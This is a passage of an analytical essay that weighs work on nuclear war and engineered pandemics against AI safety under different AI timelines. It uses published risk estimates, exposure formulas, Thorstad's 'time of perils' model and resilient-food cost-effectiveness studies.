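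The reply gives the concrete mechanism Thorstad asked for, but not a probability. Nobody has built a mirror organism, and the risk depends on how soon someone could, whether they would, and what defences would exist by then. Biosecurity researchers have good reasons not to publish detailed accounts of how to kill everyone, but this makes their estimates hard for outsiders to check, and the need for secrecy is not itself evidence that the estimates are right. For a constant hazard, it seems reasonable to treat 1 in 30 per century as near the top of the plausible range and to give substantial weight to figures a hundred times lower.

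The estimates are easier to compare as yearly chances per million.

| Estimate | Event | Yearly chance per million |
|---|---|---|
| Grilo | Extinction from nuclear war | 0.000006 |
| Tournament superforecasters, to 2030 | Extinction from nuclear war | 1.3 |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from nuclear war | 10 |
| Tournament nuclear experts, to 2030 | Extinction from nuclear war | 25 |
| Tournament superforecasters, to 2100 | Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 1.3 |
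| Tournament biological risk experts, to 2100 | Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 130 |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics | 340 |

With a ten-year timeline and a constant hazard, Ord's two figures give an N of 0.35 per cent, and the superforecasters' figures give about 0.003 per cent. The choice between these forecasters changes N more than the choice between a five-year and a fifty-year timeline.

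Ord's book also gives 1 in 30 for risks from human activity that nobody has foreseen and 1 in 50 for a group that includes nanotechnology and dystopian regimes. Including them would more than double his total, but a nuclear weapons treaty or a mask stockpile would do little to reduce most of them. These risks belong in N for estimates of humanity's chance of reaching the transition, but most of them don't belong in the share of N that nuclear and pandemic projects can remove.

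### How AI changes the hazard

All these figures become less useful if AI changes the hazard before the transition arrives. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about how AI might change biological risk (*Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*). The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent. The median rose to 1.5 per cent if AI reached certain performance levels, such as matching teams of experts on a virology troubleshooting test.

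AI may already be close to those levels. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on a test of this kind in spring 2025. Beating individual experts is easier than matching a team, but newer models have come out since.

An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is still far smaller than an existential catastrophe. If existential risk also rose fivefold, Ord's 340 in a million would become 1,700 in a million, or 0.17 per cent a year. But whether it rises that much depends on whom AI helps. A chatbot that helps an amateur work with a known disease makes a 100,000-death epidemic more likely, but doesn't bring the amateur much closer to a disease that could kill everyone. Helping a skilled team design a new disease could add little to the yearly number of epidemics but a lot to the existential risk. Most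 of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices.

Evidence from early 2026 suggests that AI hadn't yet helped novices much in the laboratory. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices five laboratory tasks, with help from either a mid-2025 language model or the internet without AI. Only 5 to 7 per cent of each group completed the three core tasks, with no significant difference between the groups. If the groups were equal in size, only about four or five people in each finished those tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The models it tested are also now more than a year old.

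When Google and Anthropic had experts try to get help with biological threats from newer models, the models generally sped up the experts' research but tended to confuse novices. OpenAI warned in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 was "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. Anthropic said it wasn't sure how its test results would translate into the real world.

Lack of knowledge may not be the main obstacle to biological attacks. Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* (2026), and they think biological weapons are rare partly because they are bad weapons. An attacker can't aim a virus or control when it spreads, and vaccinating one's own side would reveal the plan. Olvera counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. AI makes biological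 attacks easier to plan, but it does the same for bombings and cyberattacks, so it doesn't yet give attackers much reason to switch to biological weapons.

This applies best to attackers who want something they could get by other means. It doesn't cover laboratory accidents or attackers who aim to kill as many people as possible. Ord reasons that very few people want to cause a catastrophic pandemic, but as more become able to, the chance grows that one of them will want to. The yearly risk of an attack is then roughly proportional to the number of people able to carry one out.

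Nobody knows how many people could misuse a viral genome, even today. Two experts estimated for Olvera how many people in American universities have the skills and access to do it. One said 6,000 to 10,000, and the other said 40 to 70. They disagreed mainly about how hard one technical step is and whether colleagues would notice someone working in the lab at night. Their estimates differ by more than a factor of 100, which is much larger than the fivefold increase the median expert expected from AI. The fivefold figure is therefore better evidence about the direction of change than about the level of h.

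There is less evidence on how AI affects the risk of nuclear war. Forethought suggests that war between great powers may be especially likely in the run-up to superintelligence, since a country might attack rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. The danger could pass once one side has that advantage, or once several countries use AI to negotiate a stable settlement. If progress is very sudden, one country might gain the advantage before the others realise they have a reason to fight, while slow progress gives governments more time to agree treaties. Such a war counts as non-AI risk because people choose to start it, but it behaves more like a step risk, so five years of ordinary tension followed by a race isn't necessarily much safer than 30 years followed by the same race.

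### Can AI raise biological risk before it lowers it?

Some people favour building superintelligence quickly because it could protect humanity from engineered pandemics. Michael Dickens argues against this in *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026). He says even the best scientist couldn't currently create a pathogen that kills everyone, because humanity doesn't know enough biology. Without AI, humanity would probably learn enough within the next hundred years. If AI produces a hundred years of progress in the next decade, humanity would have that knowledge by 2036.

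On this argument, it isn't enough for AI systems to refuse to help make weapons. Their refusals are easy to get around, and at least one developer will probably safeguard its model less well than the others. Even perfect refusals wouldn't solve the problem, because general advances in biology would still put dangerous pathogens within human reach. Dickens doesn't see how scientists could advance the whole field without learning the dangerous parts too.

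He also thinks that AI could remove the danger completely only by taking control of all biological research, which in practice means controlling nearly everything. On this view, keeping AI-driven biological risk low requires a very short period between AI that speeds up biology and AI that controls the world. But a short period leaves little time to solve alignment, so the risk of AI takeover is highest in the scenarios where biological risk is lowest.

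Dickens claims that it doesn't matter here whether pathogens are easier to develop or to defend against, since the ability to cause extinction would go from roughly zero to more than zero either way. This shows that the risk would rise, but an estimate of h depends on the size of the increase, which good defences could keep small.

One reader objected that the argument assumes AI will speed up biology but not the systems for managing its dangers. He or she drew a comparison with computer security, where a developer with a new model that finds software flaws can use it to fix them before anyone else can exploit them. Another reader doubted that the comparison holds. He thinks defenders have the advantage in computer security, but sees no such reassurance in biology, where countries have mostly failed to install better air filtering or monitor sewage for new diseases even after Covid. He also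 guessed that some governments may already be able to build a world-ending pathogen but have no reason to. If so, the present risk isn't zero, and AI matters mainly because it spreads that ability to people who want to use it.

In a third reply, a reader accepted most of the analysis but rejected the choice between speeding AI up and slowing it down. Developers could steer AI towards defence by choosing what data to gather and what to train it for, and governments could use it to watch for early signs of an attack. The reader expected this to gain a lot of time, though not unlimited time. The air cleaning and sequencing that Ord favours fit this approach well, because they work against pathogens nobody has seen before and research on them gives little help to an attacker. They don't refute Dickens, who grants that science might even be safer per unit of research with AI doing it, but they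 show that the danger from a century of biology depends partly on what people build along the way.

### Risk per year or risk per unit of progress

Dickens's argument raises the question of whether to model h as constant per year or as proportional to the pace of biological discovery. Suppose the next century of biology, at its ordinary speed, would carry a 2 per cent risk of existential catastrophe, and AI compresses that century of research into ten years. If the risk is constant at 0.02 per cent a year, the total over those ten years is only 0.2 per cent. If the risk comes from the discoveries, the total is still 2 per cent, because humanity makes all of them, and the yearly risk rises to 0.2 per cent.

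| What the hazard follows | 100 years, ordinary speed | 10 years, ten times the speed | 10 years, ordinary speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Scientific progress | 2% | 2% | 0.2% |

In symbols, let a be the part of the yearly hazard that follows calendar time, k the risk that comes with one ordinary year's worth of progress, and s the speed of science, with s = 1 for the ordinary speed. Then

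h = a + ks,

and the cumulative risk over a timeline of T years is approximately

N = aT + ksT.

A shorter timeline always reduces aT. It reduces ksT only if less science gets done before the transition, which may not be the case if the timeline is short because AI is speeding up science.

With Ord's figures, N can change by a factor of nearly ten depending on whether pandemic risk accumulates with calendar time or with progress. If nuclear risk accumulates with calendar time, it is 0.01 per cent over a ten-year timeline. Engineered pandemics add about 0.34 per cent if their risk does the same. If their risk accumulates with progress instead, and a century of progress happens in those ten years, they add the full century's risk of 3.3 per cent.

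The risk before the transition therefore depends heavily on how much of the acceleration comes before it. An AI that produces a century of biology in a decade is transformative on any reasonable definition. If science only doubles its speed for the five years before the transition, humanity will have had ten ordinary years of progress by then and, in the 2 per cent example, a risk of 0.2 per cent. The other 90 years of progress, with the remaining 1.8 percentage points of risk, come during or after the transition. Whether that progress is still dangerous depends on whether AI has made people safer by then.

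Shorter AI timelines probably reduce some biological risks more than others. Laboratory accidents should rise with the number of risky experiments, so doing the same research in fewer years wouldn't avoid them. Deliberate attacks require people who are both able and willing to kill, and such people take time to appear, plan and act. Once the ability exists, each extra year gives more of them a chance to attack, so a shorter timeline does reduce this risk.

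Compression could even raise the total above 2 per cent. Passing laws, building factories and installing ventilation systems all take time, and some of this work may not speed up as much as research does. Dickens worries that there will be less time between experts first foreseeing a dangerous technology and almost anyone being able to use it. If a defence takes five years to install and the warning time falls from 20 years to two, humanity goes three years without protection.

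### A test against Forethought's estimates

Forethought's note on timelines and leverage contains one of the few sets of risk estimates that vary with the arrival date of advanced AI. In it, Mia and Will each guessed the chance of avoiding "other catastrophic risks", mainly war and biological weapons, if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Subtracting each guess from 100 per cent gives the risk.

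| Fully automated AI research by the end of | Approximate wait from January 2026 | Mia's risk | Will's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2 years | 3% | 1.5% |
| 2035 | 10 years | 4% | 3% |
| 2045 | 20 years | 5% | 4.5% |

The wait grows tenfold from the first row to the last, but Mia's risk rises by only two-thirds and Will's only triples. If all the risk came from a constant hazard during the wait, a 3 per cent risk in the first row would become about 26 per cent in the last.

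A fixed risk plus a yearly amount closely matches both Mia's and Will's figures. Mia's are close to 2.8 per cent plus 0.11 percentage points for each year of waiting, and Will's to 1.2 per cent plus 0.17 points. On this reading, more than 90 per cent of Mia's risk in the 2027 scenario, and nearly 80 per cent of Will's, does not depend on the length of the wait. The fixed part could be the risk from a given amount of biological progress, or from the race to build superintelligence.

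Another explanation is that the danger continues after AI research becomes automated. The estimates cover roughly the next century, so they include catastrophes before and after that milestone. Will's figures would be almost exactly proportional to the years of exposure if the hazard lasted seven years beyond it. For Mia's figures, the hazard would have to last about 25 years beyond it. With only three numbers from each author, we can't tell which explanation is right.

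The conditions on the estimates make them hard to use as N. Will and Mia both assumed that AI doesn't take over and that no group of fewer than 20 people ends up in control of nearly all the world's resources. They also counted disasters that humanity survives but that make its long-term future worse, for example by weakening democracy. Will attributed only about half of the expected loss to extinction. His estimate of 0.17 percentage points a year and Mia's of 0.11 are three to five times the 0.035 per cent implied by Ord's figures for nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The broader definition may explain much of the difference.

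Mia described her numbers as "illegible guesses", and she and Will both thought the simplifying assumptions behind their calculation were too strong. Their reasoning is a little more informative than the numbers. Mia expected longer timelines to bring better policies and technical defences against biological weapons, but also more people able to build them and more time to do so. Will thought the risk would grow because a longer timeline means a longer "time of perils". Neither treated the risk as proportional to the length of the timeline, so using a single constant h in the exposure formula requires a stronger assumption about short timelines than they made.

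## Deciding what carries across the AI transition

Under the cut-off assumption, the comparison can leave out any nuclear war or pandemic that comes after the AI transition. If the transition ends in catastrophe, the assumption holds almost automatically, because a later war or pandemic would have very little left to destroy.

If the transition goes well, the assumption needs an argument. The usual one is that a superintelligent AI with the goals people intended could remove the other risks. It might develop a vaccine within days of an outbreak, or help governments verify disarmament so thoroughly that no country could cheat. It would have to do something like this fairly soon.

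Aldred thought the assumption was fair. Michael Aird, whose conversations with Aldred had partly inspired the argument, agreed with nearly everything else but was less sure about this. He thought the assumption was at least 50 per cent likely to be roughly true, but not 99 per cent likely to be almost entirely true. He added that the chance it is false should affect which work people choose.

Aird pointed to the Industrial Revolution, since AI only has to change the world as much as that did to count as TAI. Many countries, religions and political systems that existed before the Industrial Revolution lasted for a century or more after it. People who campaigned early for democracy or the abolition of slavery also improved the industrial world that followed, in ways they could probably have predicted. If they had known where industry was about to take off, they could have done more good by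 concentrating on the countries that would become powerful.

War outlasted the Industrial Revolution too, and industry made it deadlier. But people still governed every country afterwards, whereas after a good AI transition, AI systems far more capable than any past government might make many of the decisions. The comparison is a good reason to be less than 99 per cent sure of the cut-off assumption, but we can't use it to work out how much less.

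### Does AI make other work useless?

Researchers at Rethink Priorities, which studies how to do the most good with limited resources, considered three arguments for the stronger claim that the arrival of advanced AI makes work on other problems useless, or nearly so.

The first claim is that aligned AI will solve the other problems. The researchers want an explanation of how it would do so, since solving a problem often takes more than intelligence. A new invention still has to become practical and reliable, and then people have to build it and agree to use it. For example, scientists have already produced extraordinary treatments for HIV, but by one estimate political decisions in the United States will cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030. An aligned AI that obeys human laws would also have to work around any laws that block its solutions.

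They suggest judging whether AI will solve a problem by asking how many separate things have to go right, whether AI is good at each of them, and whether an opponent will also have AI. The last question is not a problem for malaria, because nobody profits from making it harder to treat. Nuclear war is a poor candidate on all three. Preventing it depends on several governments trusting each other, and each would have AI working for its own side. Engineered pandemics are in between, since AI can speed up vaccines and detection but can also help attackers. The cut-off assumption therefore seems safer for natural pandemics than for engineered ones, and least safe for nuclear war.

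Estimates of how long solutions would take are also disputed. One reader argued that AI-designed factories and very rich investors could cut years of construction to perhaps two. The researchers, whose example was lab-grown meat, conceded that building production capacity probably wouldn't be the main obstacle, but they still expected that social and legal barriers would be. That is a problem for disarmament, which faces the same kinds of barriers.

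The second argument is that misaligned AI will kill everyone, so nothing else matters. The researchers reply that a worldwide nuclear war would also make most other work pointless, yet hardly anyone concludes that people should work only on preventing one. On Ord's figures, AI is a hundred times more likely than nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, but the researchers see this as a difference of degree. If humanity has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe, other work keeps about 90 per cent of its value, which is the factor 1 − A in the ledger. For someone who puts A at 90 per cent, other work keeps only a tenth of its value.

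The third argument is that AI will change the world so unpredictably that people should save their resources and wait. But later decision-makers nearly always know more, so this reasoning could justify waiting forever. Experts also leave a field that stops paying them, and might not be available when they are needed again. And if AI's effects are too unpredictable to plan around, that is also a problem for much of today's AI safety work. A simpler objection for nuclear war and pandemics is that some of the harm could happen during the wait.

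All three arguments treat the value of the future as depending on how the AI transition goes. If other work has no independent effect on what happens after the transition, the only useful thing to do is make the transition go well. And if only direct AI safety work can do that, people should work only on AI safety directly.

The researchers doubt that there will be a bottleneck. They expect many events spread over years and places, with different effects in each, whereas the argument depends on a single event that ends in either utopia or extinction. They cite Bertrand Russell's 1951 prediction that, unless something quite unforeseeable occurred, one of three things would happen by the end of the century: human life would end, civilisation would fall back into barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population, or a single world government would hold all the major weapons. None of these happened,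 and conventional weapons, diplomacy and international agreements from before the bomb continued to matter.

Russell's mistake is a warning against dramatic lists of possibilities, but it is weak evidence about the cut-off assumption, because nuclear weapons can't do research or run a government. If AI changed the world only as much as the bomb did, it wouldn't count as transformative, so we should lengthen T rather than lower the chance that TAI ends the exposure. The example does help with the years before TAI, since a forecaster in 1951 who stopped working on conventional arms control because the atomic age had begun would have stopped much too early.

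Their remaining objections are to the idea that only AI safety work can improve the transition. Even if other work were useless, that wouldn't show that AI safety work is useful, and some people who set out to make AI safe have probably sped up its development. Other work can also help the transition directly. For example, biosecurity builds monitoring systems and habits of international cooperation that governments might need in an AI crisis.

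Several readers thought the article had answered the wrong question. One accepted that AI leaves plenty of other work about as valuable as before, but argued that AI safety may be far more valuable. In that case, AI has *outweighed* the other work without *undercutting* it. The researchers deliberately left that comparison out, though they doubted that AI safety is always more valuable. They gave an example of AI making other work more valuable. Making it harder to buy the ingredients of a biological weapon achieves little while hardly anyone knows how to build one, but a lot more once AI supplies the knowledge.

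The readers have a point. In the ledger, undercutting lowers N, while outweighing depends on A and on how much a unit of effort can achieve. Refuting the claim that nuclear work is useless raises N, but N could still be far smaller than A. Another reader proposed the milder claim that AI removes 50 to 90 per cent of the value of other work. The researchers rejected a single discount because AI raises the value of some projects. For nuclear war and pandemics, it is better to estimate the discount than to choose between zero and 100 per cent. The discount depends partly on how persistent the hazard is.

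### The time of perils

People who put a very high value on preventing existential catastrophe usually believe that humanity is living through a "time of perils". On this view, existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. David Thorstad challenges this idea in *High risk, low reward*.

He begins with a model of Ord's in which every century is worth the same amount, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r, forever. The expected value of the future is then

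v(1 − r)/r.

If every century carries a 20 per cent risk, the future is worth only four times as much as one century. Whatever the level of risk, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv, where v is the value of one century. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one extra century, because later centuries would be just as dangerous.

The result changes if the danger ends. Suppose the perilous period lasts P centuries, including this one, and the safe future after it is worth V. The value of the same cut in risk is then

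fv[1 − (1 − r)^P] + fr(1 − r)^(P−1)V.

The first part is at most v. Nearly all the value comes from the second part, which multiplies the reduction in this century's risk, fr, by the chance of surviving the other perilous centuries and by the value of reaching safety. The table gives Thorstad's results for cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth, measured in centuries of value.

| Risk per century afterwards | Peril lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
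|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The value is very large only if the peril is short and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20 per cent chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should do a great deal to survive until Monday, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time.

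Thorstad finds the usual reasons to expect a short peril too weak. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, partly by becoming more united. But several countries already contain at least 5 per cent of the world's people, so uniting the world would give each of their governments at most 20 times as many people to protect. Thorstad thinks the risk would have to fall by much more than that change could achieve. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will choose to spend more on safety. Thorstad answers that most of the feared risks come from new technology, and that safety technology can be dangerous too, since equipment for steering an asteroid away from Earth could also steer one towards it.

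The one argument he leaves for another occasion is that AI could end the peril by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. If he is right about everything else, AI is the main reason left to expect safety soon. The cut-off assumption then reduces the value of nuclear and pandemic work relative to AI safety, but it also supports the claim that preventing any existential catastrophe is enormously valuable. Someone who rejects the assumption to defend nuclear work needs another reason to think the danger will end, or has to accept that preventing a nuclear catastrophe is worth much less than longtermists usually claim.

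The comparison between causes can hold even if AI doesn't lower other risks enough to make the future enormously valuable. Suppose a good transition cuts Ord's total risk for nuclear war and pandemics from about 3.4 per cent a century to 0.34 per cent. Most of the danger would then be over, so leaving the rest of this century out of the ledger would change little. But if the 0.34 per cent risk continued forever, the future would be worth about 290 centuries, far short of millions of years. Thorstad's challenge therefore matters more for the value of either kind of work than for how the two rank.

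When Thorstad presented his argument on a forum, one reader replied that an AI able to kill people on other planets could, if aligned, protect them from most other threats. Another wasn't sure that even a well-aligned AI would keep human values for millions of years. Thorstad granted that, on many assumptions, a one-in-a-million chance of permanent safety would make reducing risk astronomically valuable. But he thinks we need a good argument even for a chance that small, and that without help from AI, it is easier to imagine the risk falling for a while and then rising again.

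### Counting years after the transition

Partial belief in the cut-off assumption can go straight into the exposure calculation. Let q be the chance that the non-AI hazard carries on at its old level after a good transition, and let H be the number of years from now until it ends anyway. Each year between T and H then counts as a fraction q of a year, so

effective exposure = T + q(H − T).

If q is 0.2 and H is 100, a 5-year timeline gives 5 + 0.2 × 95 = 24 effective years, and a 50-year timeline gives 50 + 0.2 × 50 = 60. The longer timeline then has 2.5 times as much exposure, compared with 10 times without persistence.

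| q | Effective years, T = 5 | Effective years, T = 50 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 50.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.2 | 24 | 60 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 52.5 | 75 | 1.4 |

Read loosely, Aird's two statements put q between 0.01 and 0.5. That range is so wide that short timelines could greatly weaken the case for nuclear work or hardly affect it.

On Ord's figures, nuclear war and engineered pandemics carry a risk of about 0.035 per cent a year. With q at 0.2, the total risk under a 5-year timeline is 0.84 per cent, nearly five times the 0.175 per cent it would be if no risk persisted after the transition. Under a 50-year timeline, the total is 2.1 per cent, only a fifth more than the 1.75 per cent without persistence.

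As long as the yearly risk is small, it makes little difference whether q is the chance that the whole hazard persists or the fraction that is sure to persist. A 20 per cent chance that the hazard stays the same gives nearly the same total as a certain 80 per cent fall in the hazard.

If Forethought's estimates reflect a hazard that outlasts the transition, they imply values for q. With q at 0.2 and H at 100, effective exposure is 0.8 × (T + 25), which rises with the timeline in the same way as Mia's figures. Will's figures correspond to a q of about 0.07 with the same H. A q of 0.2 is therefore plausible.

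H matters as much as q. If the hazard could last 1,000 years instead of 100, a q of 0.2 would give 204 effective years for the 5-year timeline and 240 for the 50-year one, so the date of the transition would barely matter. But few people can usefully estimate the chance of a nuclear war in the year 2800.

A common mistake is to set q low because AI will probably kill everyone. To see why this is wrong, call the non-AI risk after a good transition M. Humanity's chance of surviving everything is then

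(1 − N)(1 − A)(1 − M).

Someone who removed all non-AI risk, before and after the transition, would gain

(1 − A)[1 − (1 − N)(1 − M)].

The factor 1 − A already includes the chance that AI ruins the future. Since q describes only what happens if the transition goes well, lowering q because of misaligned AI would count the same danger twice. The gain from removing AI risk becomes A(1 − N)(1 − M), which is slightly smaller than before because humanity might survive the transition and still die in a war.

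The extra years count only for work whose effects last long enough to reach them. Suppose a stockpile of masks is usable for ten years. If TAI comes in five years, the stockpile covers five ordinary years and five that count for a fifth each, or six effective years. If TAI comes in 50 years, all ten years count in full. The possible dangers of the 2090s add nothing to the stockpile's value, because the masks will no longer be usable by then.

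Lasting work has to survive the transition itself. Suppose two countries dismantle most of their warheads. If nuclear war is still a danger after the transition, AI-run factories might let them rebuild in months. Say there is a 25 per cent chance that the disarmament still holds if the hazard persists. Each year after the transition is then worth only 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 of a year, and the 5-year timeline gives 9.75 effective years instead of 24. The 50-year timeline gives 52.5, so the ratio between them goes back up to 5.4.

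People after the transition could also do some of this work themselves, with much better tools. That makes it less valuable to do now, even if the danger persists and today's work would have lasted. The value falls most for research that an AI could easily repeat, and least for work that depends on trust developed over years.

### Catastrophes that make the transition worse

The comparison so far includes only nuclear wars and pandemics that are themselves existential catastrophes. Smaller disasters are much more likely, and they could also change how the AI transition goes. A war might put a different government or company in the lead on AI, as Shulman suggested. Survivors of a terrible war might also be more fearful and more willing to accept a dictatorship, and could build those values into powerful AI. Countries that had just fought each other would find it harder to agree on AI safety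 rules.

The size of this effect is the chance of such a disaster multiplied by the amount it would raise A. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity at about 0.066 per cent a year, or 0.33 per cent over a 5-year timeline. Suppose, for illustration, that such a war would raise A from 10 to 20 per cent. The expected increase in A would then be 0.033 percentage points. That is nearly seven times the direct existential risk from nuclear war over the same five years, which is about 0.005 per cent on Ord's figures.

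Nobody has a good estimate of that 10-point rise, and it could even be negative. A war that destroyed chip factories and data centres would delay AI, which might give alignment researchers more time, though the war could also scatter them. Delay is the one effect that could plausibly help, since it's hard to see how worse values or less cooperation would.

A short timeline still leaves fewer years in which such a war could happen, but a long one gives the world time to recover from an early war before the transition. If governments and institutions take 20 years to recover, only wars in the last 20 years before the transition do much damage to it. A 5-year timeline has 5 such years and a 50-year timeline has 20, so the longer timeline has 4 times as many instead of 10 times. If recovery takes 10 years, it has twice as many, and if recovery takes 5, the two timelines are equally exposed.

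Some benefits don't depend on exposure. If diplomats improve relations between the United States and China to prevent a nuclear war, those better relations could also help the two countries reach an agreement on AI, even if there would have been no war without the diplomats' work. This benefit only has to arrive before the transition. Rethink Priorities' researchers were careful not to claim that such work is the best way to improve the transition, and someone whose main aim is an AI agreement would probably do better to work on one directly.

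### Resilient foods against AI safety

Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, tried to quantify a comparison that includes some of this indirect damage. Resilient foods are those that people could produce with little sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed, sugar made from wood, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. Smoke from a full-scale nuclear war could block the sun for 5 to 10 years. By one estimate, about 90 per cent of survivors would starve if they had only the food now in storage.

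The model has one part for food and one for AI safety, and both estimate how much of humanity's long-term potential a dollar saves. Nearly every input is uncertain, so a computer draws each one from a range of values, up to 32,000 times, and produces a spread of results. Denkenberger chose the inputs for one version of the food part, partly from a survey of researchers on global catastrophes, and Sandberg chose them for the other.

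| Average input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war between the US and Russia | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Long-term potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss that food research and planning would prevent | 30% | 20% |
| Cost of the research and planning | $80 million | $40 million |
| Years for which it stays useful | 20 | 75 |

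The second row includes damage to the AI transition. The survey covered every kind of lost potential, and its examples included extinction, a collapse without recovery, and worse values in AI. The model also includes smaller disasters that cut the world's food supply by about a tenth.

The model covers AI risk over 100 years, a longer period than it uses for resilient foods, partly because AGI would make those foods useless, either by destroying humanity or by providing much better technology for surviving a famine. So Denkenberger and colleagues accept the cut-off assumption for the food itself, but not for the effects of a war that happens before AGI. They assume that about 500 people will be working on AI safety when dangerous systems arrive, and that doubling the total work would prevent 3 per cent of the bad outcomes.

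The table compares spending on resilient foods with extra spending on AI safety after that field has received $3 billion. The ratios compare the average cost-effectiveness of the two, and the percentages are the model's probabilities that the food spending is better.

| Spending on resilient foods | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar | 400 times, 98% | 100 times, 99% |
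| Average over the whole programme | 20 times, 92% | 10 times, 97% |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 times, 84% | 3 to 4 times, 93% |

Much of the advantage comes from how little had been spent on resilient foods, less than $1 million at the time. The model assumes that each further dollar achieves less than the one before, so it favours a field with almost no funding over one with billions. To make AI safety better than the next dollar for resilient foods, the team had to set three inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges in the survey version and five in Sandberg's.

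The tests are limited evidence of robustness, because they only moved inputs within the ranges the team had chosen. Multiplying the first two rows of inputs gives an expected yearly loss from nuclear war of about 0.25 per cent of humanity's potential in the survey version and 0.035 per cent in Sandberg's. These figures are about 250 and 35 times Ord's yearly risk from nuclear war. Some of the gap is justified, because the model counts partial losses that Ord's definition leaves out. But a reader who accepts Ord's figure as the whole loss would have to divide the nuclear part of the benefit by about 250 in the survey version and 35 in Sandberg's, which would remove most or all of the advantage.

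The 42 per cent figure has a particularly weak basis, a survey answered by eight of the 32 researchers invited. Those eight included two of the paper's authors and four people affiliated with ALLFED, the organisation that promotes resilient foods and ran the survey. The paper acknowledges that this could have biased the answers. Sandberg's 7 per cent does not rely on the survey, though he is also an author of the paper.

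Denkenberger and colleagues also took the AI side of the comparison from unpublished work and didn't test how sensitive the results are to its inputs. If doubling the work on AI safety would prevent 30 per cent of bad outcomes instead of 3, every ratio in the table would fall to a tenth of its value, and the 100 millionth dollar spent on food would do less good than a dollar spent on AI safety in both versions.

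The two parts of the model are also independent, although a nuclear war could change AI risk or stop anyone from ever building AGI. The team recognised this and suggested connecting them in future models. The omission matters here because the survey's single figure for lost potential combines damage to the AI transition with everything else, so nobody can tell how much of the result comes from that damage. *The Unjournal*, which commissions public reviews of research, later had a cost-effectiveness analyst, a political scientist and a specialist in probability evaluate the paper, and the team published a response in 2023.

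The same team had already built a similar model for disasters that knock out electricity and industry, such as a solar storm or an extreme pandemic. *Long-term Cost-effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) found a 50 to 88 per cent chance that spending about $40 million on preparations would do more good than spending it on AGI safety. The case is weaker than for resilient foods, because the low end is only even odds, but it extends the argument from nuclear war to pandemics.

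The benefit of resilient foods is nearly proportional to the number of years for which the preparations stay useful. If AGI cuts that to five years, we roughly estimate that the survey version loses three-quarters of its benefit and Sandberg's loses more than 90 per cent. The next dollar spent on resilient foods would then be about 100 times as good as spending on AI safety in the survey version and 7 times as good in Sandberg's. The 100 millionth dollar would still be slightly better than spending on AI safety in the survey version, but only about a quarter as good in Sandberg's. If the preparations also took two years to become useful, the next dollar would be about 60 times as good in the survey version and 4 times as good in Sandberg's.

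These figures hold the AI side of the comparison fixed, although a short timeline would change that too. They suggest that a short timeline reduces the value of a large food research programme much more than the value of the first cheap steps. Denkenberger and colleagues think one of the most valuable of these steps is making sure national leaders know that resilient foods exist, which could help in a war next year.

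## Estimating what alignment work can achieve before the deadline

A constant 100 researchers working on AI alignment would do 500 researcher-years of work before transformative AI if it is five years away, and 2,000 if it is 20 years away. The longer timeline gives the field a better chance of solving the problem. But a donor who can pay for one extra researcher-year needs to know how much it would improve that chance, and it could easily help more when added to 500 researcher-years than to 2,000.

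How much more depends on how the chance of success rises as work accumulates. Nobody has measured this, and people who have modelled it have made quite different guesses.

### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

Cotton-Barratt begins with how little anyone knows. Making advanced AI safe might take 1,000 researcher-years or 100,000, and when people are that unsure, he thinks, their probabilities tend to spread over several orders of magnitude. Suppose the work required is somewhere between 100 and a million researcher-years, and is as likely to lie between 100 and 1,000 as between 1,000 and 10,000, and so on. That range has four tenfold steps, so each tenfold increase in the total work adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. After x researcher-years, the chance is

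log₁₀(x/100) / 4,

and one more researcher-year adds about 0.11/x, the slope of that curve.

The value of an extra researcher-year is therefore inversely proportional to the total work the field will do before the deadline. In the example, the field has a 17 per cent chance of success with five years and a 33 per cent chance with 20. An extra researcher-year adds 0.022 percentage points with five years and only 0.005 with 20, about a quarter as much. If the possible difficulties covered eight orders of magnitude instead of four, an extra researcher-year would be worth half as much on either timeline, so the ratio would stay the same.

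In this estimate, a shorter timeline raises the value of an extra year of research but not of an extra researcher. Someone who joins now and stays until AI arrives contributes 5 years of work on the short timeline and 20 on the long one. Either way, that is 1 per cent of the field's total and adds about 0.11 percentage points to the chance of success, because each year of work is four times as valuable on the short timeline but the researcher has a quarter as many years. A comparison with work on nuclear war has to use the same unit on both sides, and a year of work or a fixed sum of money is usually the most convenient.

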